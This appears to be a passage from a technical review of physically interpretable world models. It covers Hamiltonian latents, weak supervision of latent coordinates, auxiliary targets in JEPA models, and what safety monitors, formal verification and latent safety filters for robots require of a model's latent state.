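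Botev and colleagues compare models by scoring images, so their comparison cannot show which model's latents are most physical. They consider how to evaluate latent dynamics an unsolved problem. They point out that a model that always outputs a black image can have a lower average pixel error than one that has learned the right motion but runs slightly out of time with the video.

### Friction, contacts and wrong equations

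A real pendulum slows down, and a model that conserves energy cannot represent this with only a position and a momentum. Greydanus and colleagues tested their Hamiltonian network on measurements from a real pendulum with a little friction. Its test loss was 0.0060, compared with 0.0022 for an ordinary network. They call the assumption of a conserved quantity a fundamental limitation and suggest modelling friction separately.

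Botev and colleagues' simulations show one way to do so, with

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} - \lambda\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = -\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\Big)^2.$$

A single constant $\lambda$ is enough if friction is proportional to velocity. Friction between dry surfaces usually needs a different term, so the designer has to know which kind of friction to expect. In the table above, friction also makes the neural ODE trained in both directions perform worse, perhaps because a system with friction gains energy when run backwards.

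With enough latents, the Hamiltonian form might not restrict the motion at all. For any law $\dot s = f(s)$, with or without friction, the Hamiltonian $H(q,p) = p\cdot f(q)$ gives $dq/dt = f(q)$, so $q$ follows the law exactly, while $p$ can be an auxiliary quantity that the decoder ignores. HGN rules out this particular construction by requiring $H$ to be a function of $p$ plus a function of $q$.

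Contacts are a problem because they are short. A collision that lasts 0.01 seconds resembles half an oscillation on a stiff spring, with a frequency of $\pi/0.01 \approx 314$ radians per second. The leapfrog method becomes unstable if its step exceeds 2 divided by this frequency, about 0.006 seconds. With frames 0.05 seconds apart, the model would need at least eight steps per frame and a very steep $H$ near the surface. Botev and colleagues left out the contacts that arise in robotics, so their results don't show how these models would handle a gripper or a pushed block.

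When the designer supplies the equations, a wrong equation can distort the constants the model estimates. Suppose an object falls from rest and drag decelerates it at a rate of 0.5 times its velocity per second, but the model's equation includes only gravity. Matching the object's position after one second gives a gravity of 8.4 m/s² instead of 9.81, and matching it after two seconds gives 7.2. An estimate that changes with the length of the clip is a sign that the equation is missing something.

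An ordinary decoder can hide the same mistake. If every clip shows the object released at rest from the same height, its current height determines the time since release. The encoder can then output a distorted height that accelerates at a constant rate, and the decoder can undo the distortion. The frames look right and the latent fits the wrong equation exactly, but it is no longer proportional to height. Clips that start from different heights would reveal the problem, because no single distortion works for all of them. A decoder that draws the object at its latent position cannot undo the distortion, so the wrong equation causes visible errors in the predicted frames.

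## How much supervision ties latents to physical quantities?

The most direct way to give a latent coordinate a physical meaning is to train it on measurements of the quantity it should represent. Measurements in degrees, for example, determine which quantity the coordinate represents, its unit and its sign, which built-in physics often does not. Peper and colleagues recommend using whatever measurements are available, whether exact labels for every frame, labels for a few frames, noisy estimates or intervals. Weaker supervision is usually easier to obtain, but it constrains the latent state less.

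### From exact labels to intervals

Suppose a latent state has 64 numbers and the first, $z_1$, should be a pendulum's angle $\theta$. Adding $(z_1-\theta)^2$ to the loss rules out every change of coordinates that alters $z_1$. This term doesn't constrain the other 63 numbers, which may contain a second, distorted copy of the angle. If the decoder and the dynamics use that copy instead of $z_1$, changing $z_1$ will not affect the predictions.

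Exact labels also can't supply information that the encoder's input lacks, such as velocity when the input is a single frame. If a pendulum swings left and right equally often, its average angular velocity at every angle is zero, so a velocity coordinate trained on single frames with squared error would always be zero.

When only some frames have labels, a network can train on those first and then use its own predictions as labels for the rest. This works only if the labelled frames cover the range of motion, because otherwise the network trains on its own mistakes.

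An interval label such as "between 1.0 and 1.5 m" gives no penalty anywhere inside the interval. Peper and colleagues suggest adding a smoothness loss,

$$\sum_t \|p_t - 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2}\|^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the estimated position at time $t$. This penalises acceleration, including real acceleration. At 50 frames per second, free fall contributes 0.004 m to the expression inside the bars, while independent errors of 0.01 m per frame contribute about 0.024 m, so the loss mainly removes noise. At 10 frames per second, free fall contributes 0.098 m, and the loss mainly penalises the real motion.

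### The Physically Interpretable World Model

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, combine noisy labels with equations of motion whose constants are unknown. For each frame, their model receives 50 sampled estimates of the physical state. Its interpretability loss compares the physical part of the latent state, $z_p$, with the average $\hat\mu$ of those samples:

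$$\mathcal{L}_{interp} = \|z_p - \hat\mu\|^2.$$

Mao and colleagues compare two ways of obtaining $z_p$. In the intrinsic design, one encoder turns the image into $(z_p, z_v)$, where $z_v$ holds everything else the decoder needs, such as the background. With continuous latents, it minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z_p-\hat\mu\|^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_v|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

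The KL term applies only to $z_v$, so storing a second copy of the position there would increase the loss. The decoder can already read the position from $z_p$.

With discrete latents, each of the 512 codebook entries has a learned visual part and a fixed physical part, a point on a grid of physical values. The model averages the physical parts of the entries it selects for an image. A regular grid over four state variables would allow only four values per variable, so neighbouring grid points would be 1.6 m apart for a cart on a 4.8 m track. Averaging can produce values in between, but each image patch then needs an entry that both matches its appearance and moves the average towards the correct physical values.

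The extrinsic design first trains an ordinary VAE or VQ-VAE without labels. A second encoder then converts the frozen visual latents into $z_p$. This second encoder is essentially a nonlinear probe trained on noisy labels, except that the model also uses its output to predict and generate future frames. Like any probe, it can't recover information about a small ball if the visual encoder has discarded it. In the intrinsic design, the labels also train the image encoder, which can make it retain that information.

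Training has up to three stages:

1. In the extrinsic design only, train the visual autoencoder on images and freeze its encoder.
2. Train the encoder that outputs $z_p$, using the labels, and freeze it.
3. Train the unknown constants in the equations of motion by comparing predicted states with the labels.

Freezing the encoder before the third stage stops the dynamics from shifting $z_p$ away from its labelled meaning, but it also stops the encoder from learning from prediction errors. This matters because the model calculates velocity from two successive encoded states. The velocity error of 0.71 m/s in the earlier cart example would by itself put the cart's predicted position off by about 0.4 m after 30 steps of 0.02 seconds.

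### Which variant works best?

Mao and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories of at least 50 steps in each of three simulated environments, using both random actions and trained controllers.

| Environment | Known equations | Constants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Mechanics of a cart and a pole | Both masses, the pole's length, the size of the push |
| Lunar Lander | Thrust from the lander's engines | Power of the main and side engines |
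| DonkeyCar, a small racing car | Bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel | Distance between the wheels |

Mao and colleagues then compared predicted and true states over 30 steps. Among the extrinsic models, the discrete one had the lowest and most stable errors. The continuous intrinsic model came close to the best extrinsic models and in some cases did better, while the discrete intrinsic model was less stable. They suggest that a codebook filters out visual noise if the physical encoder is separate, but makes training harder if one encoder does both jobs.

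They call the discrete extrinsic design optimal, but the continuous intrinsic one did better in another of their tests. In that test, they gave a fixed controller reconstructed images instead of real ones and measured how well it still chose the right actions. The table shows the results with the noisiest labels.

| Design | DonkeyCar, action error | Lunar Lander, correct actions | CartPole, correct actions |
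|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, continuous | 0.15 | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Intrinsic, discrete | 0.32 | 78.3% | 87.2% |
| Extrinsic, continuous | 0.22 | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| Extrinsic, discrete | 0.19 | 84.5% | 92.5% |

The continuous intrinsic model had a better average than the discrete extrinsic one in all three environments and at all three noise levels. The differences are about as large as the reported spreads, so neither is clearly better. The test measures whether the reconstructed images contain what the controller needs, not whether $z_p$ is accurate.

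The comparison with other methods is better evidence that the known equations help than that the labels do. Two of the competing dynamics models, DVBF and SINDYc (SINDy with control inputs), used latents from the same continuous autoencoder as Mao and colleagues' model. They therefore had access to the same labelled quantities, so their larger errors must come mainly from their dynamics.

### How weak are the weak labels?

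Mao and colleagues generated the labels in their experiments from the true state, although they present their method as not requiring ground-truth labels. For a quantity with range $R$, they shifted the true value by a random amount of up to $\delta R/2$ in either direction. They then drew 50 samples from a uniform distribution of width $\delta R$ around the shifted value.

Take a cart with a range of 4.8 m and $\delta = 0.1$. The shift has a standard deviation of

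$$\frac{0.1 \times 4.8\ \text{m}}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.14\ \text{m}.$$

Averaging the 50 samples adds an error of $0.14/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.02$ m, so the total error stays at about 0.14 m. Since the loss uses only this average, the model in effect receives the true position plus random noise.

Training can remove much of this noise if each frame is shifted independently, as the description suggests, because the average label for a given position is then the true position. An encoder that averages over 1,000 frames with nearly the same position could reduce the error from 14 cm to less than half a centimetre, and each data set has at least 3 million frames.

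Real sensors often have errors that don't average out. If a positioning system reads 0.2 m too far to the right throughout the data, the latent coordinate will have the same offset. The experiments show that the method tolerates random noise, but they don't test the systematic errors that make real measurements difficult to use.

### Can the equations name what the labels leave out?

The pole's mass and the lander's engine power are not labeled, but the equations name these constants and define their roles. Mao and colleagues report that the learned values came close to the true ones in CartPole and Lunar Lander. They list the masses of the cart and pole and the size of the push among CartPole's learned constants. If the model learned all three freely, the trajectories alone could not have determined them, because doubling both masses and the push leaves every acceleration unchanged. In that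 case, starting values or some unstated constraint must have set their scale.

The equations printed for Lunar Lander have no gravity term, so a lander with its engines off would keep a constant velocity. The term may be missing only from the text and not from the model.

For DonkeyCar, the learned wheel distance has no true value to compare with, because the simulator doesn't use the bicycle model. It can improve predictions without being a real distance. In the bicycle model, a car with speed $v$, steering angle $\alpha$ and wheel distance $L$ turns at a rate of $(v/L)\tan\alpha$. If the tyres slip and the car turns 10% more slowly than the formula predicts, training will make $L$ about 11% too long.

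### Four principles for combining labels with structure

Peper and colleagues, whose team included Mao and Ruchkin, treat supervision as one of four principles for building physically interpretable world models:

1. **Organise the latent state by function.** A driving model might use one part for the car's own motion, another for its relation to other cars and a third for the remaining scenery.
2. **Make latents respond correctly to known changes.** Brightening an image should not change the position, and shifting an object should change its position by the same amount.
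3. **Combine supervision of different kinds and strengths.**
4. **Split the generated image into parts, each with its own small decoder.** Smaller decoders should be easier to analyse in safety proofs.

The second principle can replace many labels. Let $f(p)$ be the latent coordinate of an object at position $p$, and require that shifting the object by any distance $d$ raise the coordinate by $d$:

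$$f(p+d) = f(p) + d.$$

Setting $p = 0$ gives $f(d) = d + f(0)$. The coordinate must therefore equal the position up to a constant offset, and one labelled frame would determine that offset. This argument requires images in which only the object moves. If a program shifts the whole picture of a lunar lander, the ground moves too, and the lander's height above the ground stays the same.

Peper and colleagues tested each principle on CartPole and Lunar Lander. They started from a VAE with 64 latents and trained the first few on physical quantities. Separating the image and state parts of the encoder reduced prediction errors over longer horizons. Training with shifted images helped at every horizon, though less on CartPole. For the third principle, they labelled positions and angles and calculated velocities from them. This also reduced errors at every horizon.

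The results for the fourth principle are less favourable. Three small decoders had 28% fewer parameters than one large decoder on CartPole and 78% fewer on Lunar Lander, but their image errors were 81% and 63% higher. The small decoders received the exact physical state, while the large one received learned latents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the image.

### Auxiliary targets in JEPAs

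In 2026, several groups added physical targets to LeWorldModel, the JEPA from earlier sections. A small network called an auxiliary head predicts the target from the latent state, and its errors also train the encoder. The researchers usually discard the head after training.

Training an auxiliary head to predict physical quantities from the latent state ties latents to those quantities more loosely than the loss used by Mao and colleagues, which requires particular coordinates to equal particular quantities. The head can undo a rotation of the latent state, so this training makes a quantity decodable without assigning it its own coordinate.

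*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot's own readings as targets. One head predicts the robot's joint angles, gripper state and hand pose from a single latent state. Another predicts the change in joint angles from two latent states up to three steps apart. Robots already record these readings, so the labels take little extra work to collect, but they don't describe the objects the robot handles.

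On a simulated arm that moves a cube, the correlation between the hand's true rotation about the vertical axis and a nonlinear probe's prediction rose from at most 0.11 to 0.98. The hand's pose was one of the training targets, so this mainly shows that the training worked. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) says such an improvement is nearly guaranteed by construction. Its own experiments trained existing models for five more epochs, and adding a state head had no effect distinguishable from that of the extra training.

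A physical target can make a large difference when the latent state lacks something the task requires. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) trained LeWorldModel on images of two balls, one that the agent controls and one that bounces on its own. Distances between latent states correlated with the bouncing ball's position (0.40) but not with the controlled ball's (0.00). The regulariser kept the latents varied, as intended, but nothing in the objective required them to vary with the controlled ball.

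Zhu and colleagues added a head that predicts the balls' bounding boxes, the rectangles that enclose them in the image. With several identical balls, the order of the labels is arbitrary. If two balls are at 1 and 3, the label could be $(1,3)$ or $(3,1)$, and a network trained on both would learn to predict $(2,2)$. The sum of the positions doesn't depend on the order, but it is 4 both for balls at 1 and 3 and for two balls at 2. The researchers therefore use sums of cosines and sines, which can tell these cases apart:

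$$\cos 1 + \cos 3 \approx -0.45, \qquad \cos 2 + \cos 2 \approx -0.83.$$

With one bouncing ball and a four-step plan, the success rate rose from 1.1% to 92.4%. The correlation for the controlled ball rose from about 0 to 0.43, but the bouncing ball's fell from 0.42 to 0.33. The gains were much smaller in environments where LeWorldModel already worked. On the block-pushing task Push-T, for example, the success rate rose from 91.2% to 95.2%.

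In the two environments with robot arms, success rates rose by about 4 to 5 percentage points, although latent distances remained uncorrelated with physical ones. The latents may still contain the physical quantities, because a probe can recover them even when latent and physical distances don't match. All the bounding boxes came from simulators, so Zhu and colleagues haven't shown how well the method works with boxes from an object detector.

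Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, use no physical labels and instead train a head to predict the action from the difference between two latent states, $z_{t+1}-z_t$. Success on the cube task rose from 64.1% with LeWorldModel to 79.3%, and in a navigation task with two rooms from 74.9% to 100%. But rotating the latents also rotates their differences, and the head can undo the rotation. The method therefore makes the latents respond to actions without determining which physical quantity each one represents.

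### Better labels without better forecasts

An auxiliary target may make a quantity easy to decode without improving the dynamics. *JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared direct state labels with a method that uses the physical state to train the predictions.

JEPA-x has one encoder for images and another for the physical state, which includes the shapes, positions and orientations of objects but not their velocities. Let $z^o$ and $z^s$ be the next latents from the two encoders, and $p^o$ and $p^s$ the predictions of those latents from past images and past physical states. A single predictor makes both predictions, and each has to match both targets. With $\bar z = (z^o+z^s)/2$, the four squared errors add up to

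$$2\|p^o-\bar z\|^2 + 2\|p^s-\bar z\|^2 + \|z^o-z^s\|^2.$$

Training therefore makes the two latents more similar and makes their average predictable from either input. Wen and colleagues remove the physical encoder after training, so the final model needs only images.

They tested the models on 22 combinations of objects and tasks, such as stacking, pushing and inserting. To measure how predictable the latents were, they froze each encoder and trained a new predictor on its latents. Drift is that predictor's error over 20 steps, relative to the error from assuming the latents don't change.

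| Training method | Object position, R-squared | Drift | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
| Images, plus a head that predicts the physical state | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
| JEPA-x | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |
| JEPA-x with physical states from the wrong episodes | 0.958 | 0.540 | 3.6% |

The head made positions easier to decode without improving forecasts or control, while JEPA-x did the reverse. The head's result resembles Tan and colleagues' finding that extra targets can make mass decodable without making the model use it correctly in forecasts. Training a head to predict the next physical state instead of the current one didn't help either; the success rate was 54.4%.

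Wen and colleagues attribute the gain to constraining how the latents change, but the variants they tested only partly support this. One variant pulled the two latents together frame by frame and used a shared predictor to predict each input's future from that input alone. Its success rate was 72.6%, which is about three quarters of the gain, and its drift was 0.158. Predicting across the two kinds of input clearly reduced drift further, but much of the improvement in control didn't require it.

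Labels also had little room to help in the multi-task setting, because a probe could already recover the object's position with an R-squared of 0.978. In a single task with a block, where the R-squared started at 0.879, the head raised it to 0.983, reduced drift from 0.507 to 0.393 and raised the success rate from 64.9% to 70.2%. These results, together with the missing ball in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, suggest that state labels help much more when the latent state lacks a quantity than when it already contains it.

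JEPA-x trains on the physical state, but this doesn't assign any individual latent coordinate to a physical quantity. Rotating both encoders' latents in the same way and adjusting the predictor to match leaves all four errors unchanged.

### What labels cannot name

Labels link latents only to quantities that someone measured. Suppose $z_p$ contains a drone's labelled position and velocity, and the rest of the latent state, $z_v$, contains the unlabelled wind. The change of coordinates described earlier is still possible within $z_v$, because it doesn't change the labelled coordinates or any predictions.

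Known equations can extend the labels to an unmeasured constant, as they do for engine power in Lunar Lander, but only if the equations include that constant. If the drone's equations leave out the wind, training may compensate by changing the drag or the motor strength. The number labeled as drag or motor strength would then partly reflect the wind.

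## Does a latent state need physical names to be useful and safe?

For most uses, a latent state doesn't need coordinates that each stand for a physical quantity. A monitor that checks a limit on distance or speed needs an accurate readout of that quantity, which can come from a probe or a labelled coordinate. A system that acts on predictions also needs dynamics that stay accurate far enough ahead. Named variables help most with formal proofs and with applying known physical laws to new systems.

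### Checking a stated limit

Suppose a robot must stop if a person is less than 2 m away. Software can enforce this rule only if it can use the latent state to compute how far away the person is. The distance doesn't need its own coordinate in the latent state, but engineers must know how large the errors in the computed distance are.

A probe can score highly and still make errors large enough to matter here. If distances in the test data are spread evenly between 0 and 20 m, an R-squared of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of 0.58 m. If the errors are normally distributed, the monitor has to raise the alarm whenever the estimated distance is below 3.8 m to catch 99.9% of people who are actually 2 m away. As a result, it will often stop the robot for people who are 3 m away.

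There may also be no usable readout. On the simulated arm described earlier, LeWorldModel's latents barely revealed the hand's rotation about the vertical axis. Yan and colleagues also probed DINOv2, an image encoder trained on far more images, and the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.50 with the true rotation.

### Proving that a limit always holds

A safety proof has to cover every state the system could be in, which is much easier with a few physical variables than with images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. The aircraft's state has two variables, its distance from the runway's centre line and its heading error, while the network's input is an image of 128 pixels.

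Their method divides the input space into cells and works out which cells the aircraft can reach from each one. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, while 128 pixels would give $10^{256}$. The range of inputs is also hard to state for images. An engineer can specify a distance of up to 11 m and a heading error of up to 30 degrees, but no simple formula describes all images that look like a runway.

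Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generator that turns the two state variables, plus two numbers for other visual variation, into a runway image. They joined it to the controller to form a single network with four inputs. For each cell, a verification tool bounds the possible steering commands, and the known equations of motion then give the cells that could come next. The bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so every cell marked safe is safe, though some cells marked unsafe may be safe too.

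In this way, Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre for every image the generator can produce, but the guarantee doesn't cover other images. The training images came from a 200 m stretch of runway in a flight simulator, and they measured how closely the generator could match each one. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still described using such generators as the state of the art.

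This proof relied on a few variables with known ranges and known equations, which an ordinary latent world model lacks. A verifier that divides the latent space into cells may also be able to prove a property in one coordinate system but not in another, even though the property holds in both. Suppose it uses square cells of width 0.1 in the rotated pendulum latents from earlier. The position is $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, so it varies by 0.14 within a cell, compared with 0.1 if position had its own coordinate. In 32 dimensions, a rotation can widen this range from 0.1 to as much as 0.57.

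### Reusing laws in new systems

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) make a different case for structured latents. They argue that training a model only to predict does not require it to organise what it learns into laws that apply elsewhere. The starkest example they cite is of models that predicted planetary orbits accurately, although probes indicated that the models had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

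One proposal is a "mechanistic world model", in which each variable has a type and each mechanism is a rule for variables of certain types. A spring mechanism, for example, would take two positions and return a force. To describe a new system, the model would select which variables to connect with which mechanisms. Training would minimise prediction error while favouring a small library of mechanisms that many systems share.

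Such reuse could favor positions in a model trained on several systems, even when the shortest equations for one system use other variables. For the two carts joined by springs, the shortest equations used the sum and difference of the positions. With a third identical cart and another identical spring added, one spring law with one constant still describes both systems in terms of positions. The corresponding normal modes need five constants: 1 and 3 for two carts, and about 0.59, 2 and 3.41 for three.

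This argument supports separating the variables but not naming them. The proposed types emerge during training, so a person would still have to find out which type means "position". No existing system implements the whole design. Posner and colleagues compare ten earlier methods and credit three with discovering variables and five with learning reusable mechanisms, but none with both. They also accept that larger predictive models might eventually develop some of these properties without special design.

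### The case for readouts

In *Physical AI*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) considers physically meaningful readouts more important than a physical name for every latent coordinate, because changing the coordinates leaves all predictions intact.

Its criterion starts from a list of questions, called queries, that the model should answer. Let $h_t$ be the history of observations and actions, $A$ a sequence of future actions and $y^q_{t+k}$ the answer to query $q$ after $k$ steps. Leaving out fixed background conditions, the latent state is sufficient if

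$$p\big(y^q_{t+k}\,|\,h_t, A\big) \approx p_{model}\big(y^q_{t+k}\,|\,\mathrm{enc}(h_t), A\big)$$

for every query and action sequence on the list. In other words, replacing the full history with the latent state must not noticeably change the answers. To predict whether a drawer will open, a model can ignore the wood's texture, but it must represent whether the drawer may be latched.

This criterion also tests the model's predictions, which a probe on encoded frames does not. Some of the models studied by Tan and colleagues would fail it, because drag could be read from their latents but their forecasts responded to drag in the wrong direction. They likewise recommend testing both whether a quantity can be read from the latents and how the forecast depends on it.

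The criterion's weakness is that someone must write the list in advance. If an investigator asks after an accident whether a wheel was slipping, and wheel slip was not on the list, the model may have discarded that information. *Physical AI* acknowledges that a state can be enough for ranking actions without being enough for estimating forces. Naming every coordinate would not solve this problem, because the names would cover only the quantities the model kept.

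### Keeping only what affects the reward

Some models predict only how much reward to expect. *Physical AI* gives the example of MuZero, a 2020 planning agent that learns the quantities it needs for planning without having to reconstruct its observations.

The principle behind such models is value equivalence. For a chosen set of value functions $v$, which estimate future reward, the model must give the same expected result as the real environment for

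$$\text{reward} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(\text{next state})\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If this holds for the value functions that the planner uses, the planner can compare actions correctly even if the model's states look nothing like physical ones.

A value-equivalent model can miss violations of a safety limit. Suppose a vehicle earns reward in proportion to its speed, and after a certain action its speed is equally likely to be 0 or 2 m/s. A model that always predicts 1 m/s gives the same expected reward, and the same expected value for every $v$ that is linear in speed. If the speed limit is 1.5 m/s, the real vehicle breaks it half the time, but the model never predicts a violation. If the reward included a penalty for speeding, the model's expected reward would no longer match the real one. Value equivalence therefore preserves only the limits included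 in the reward or the value functions.

### When a rotated latent state is enough for planning

Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner can do as well with rotated latents as with the true state. Let the latent state be $Qs$, where $s$ is the true state and $Q$ a rotation or reflection, and let the latent dynamics be the true dynamics in these coordinates. The theorem requires the cost $\ell$ to satisfy

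$$\ell(Rs, a) = \ell(s, a) \quad \text{for every rotation or reflection } R,$$

and the same for the cost of the final state. Each step of a plan then costs the same in both coordinate systems, so the best plan is the same too.

A cost on position alone violates this condition. Take the cost $p^2$ for the pendulum with position $p$ and scaled velocity $u$, and apply it to the first latent coordinate after the earlier 45-degree rotation:

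| True state $(p, u)$ | True cost $p^2$ | Latent state | Cost $z_1^2$ in latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ -1)$ | 1 | $(0,\ -1.41)$ | 0 |
| $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ | 0.25 | $(0.71,\ 0)$ | 0.5 |

The planner would select the state twice as far from the centre. Replacing $z_1^2$ with the readout $(z_1-z_2)^2/2$ fixes this, giving the correct costs of 1 and 0.25 without changing the latent coordinates.

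A planner can work towards a goal image without any readout if it encodes that image as a goal state $s^*$. The rotation then affects both states equally and leaves the distance between them unchanged, so $\|Qs-Qs^*\| = \|s-s^*\|$. Without an encoded goal, the condition would allow the cost to depend on the state only through its distance from the origin, which would exclude most goals. Using the distance to $s^*$ as the cost gives errors in position and velocity equal weight, so an engineer who cares only about position would again need a readout.

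Klindt and colleagues tested the idea on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, using 30 random start and goal pairs. For each pair, they drew a straight line between the two latent states and retrieved the images closest to it. With the encoder trained on Gaussian joint angles, the paths were statistically indistinguishable in length from straight paths in the true joint angles. The encoder trained on recorded episodes gave longer paths. The test supports the claim about geometry but did not involve planning with learned dynamics.

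### A safety filter without a physical state

Some failures are easy to recognise in an image but hard to express in physical variables, such as sweets spilling from a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for such failures that works on latents. A classifier, trained on images labelled safe or failed, gives each latent state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the failure has already happened. The method then looks for states from which failure has become unavoidable. For deterministic dynamics, their safety value satisfies

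$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(\mathrm{dyn}(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The safety value is the worst margin the robot will reach if it does its best to stay safe. For example, a car that can brake but not steer is 8 m from a wall and travelling at 10 m/s. If the margin is the distance to the wall, the current margin is +8 m. But braking at 5 m/s² takes 10 m, so the safety value is −2 m and the car can't avoid crashing.

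The latents are too large to compute $V$ exactly, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a network to approximate it on imagined rollouts. The filter lets the robot's usual controller act as long as the predicted next state's value is above a small threshold. Otherwise, it switches to the action with the highest estimated safety.

The first test used a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle, a problem whose exact answer is known. The latent filter missed 1.4% of the unsafe states, compared with 5.0% for a filter trained on the true state, but it raised more false alarms. Its safety controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for the true-state filter's controller. The latent filter did use some physical information, because it received the car's heading as an input and its failure labels came from the car's true position.

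In a simulation where a robot lifts a block from between two others, a neighbouring block fell in 36% of trials without the filter and 20% with it. On a real robot lifting an open bag of Skittles, a deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter also worked with bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&Ms bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the bags as similar, while the latent dynamics still predicted how a Skittles bag would behave.

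In theory, the filter's assurance covers only the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee in practice, because the world model, the classifier and the value network can all be wrong. These errors can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When the car's training data contained no right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe when the car could avoid failure only by turning right. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the more dangerous case, in which the world model predicts safe outcomes in unfamiliar situations and the filter then misses even known kinds of failure.

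*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new failure at runtime with a single image. The filter avoids latent states whose similarity to that image's latent state exceeds a calibrated threshold. This requires no named quantity, but similarity between latent states has to reflect what the user cares about. In the two-ball experiment described earlier, distances between LeWorldModel's latent states were unrelated to the position of the ball that the agent controlled. With such latent states, a user could not specify the failure "ball at the edge of the table" by providing an image of it.

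### What each use requires

| Use | Readout of a physical quantity | Accurate latent dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when a person is within 2 m | Yes, with known errors | No |
| Warn before a speed limit is broken | Yes, also on predicted latents | Yes, as far ahead as the warning |
| Prove that an aircraft stays on the runway | Yes, with guaranteed error bounds | Yes, with guaranteed error bounds |
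| Plan towards a goal image | No, if latent distances reflect the task | Yes, over the length of the plan |
| Avoid spills that people can label in images | No, but labelled failures | Yes, including near failures |
| Earn reward with a policy that sees every new frame | No | Often not, as the CartPole results showed |
| Predict motion under a different gravity | Yes, and gravity must be a separate, adjustable input | Yes, for the new value too |

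Only the last use, proof, calls for a physical quantity to be separate from the rest of the model. This separation is not strictly necessary, but current verification tools work best with a few physical variables. The labelled coordinates of the Physically Interpretable World Model would provide such variables, although a proof would also need a bound on the encoder's errors.
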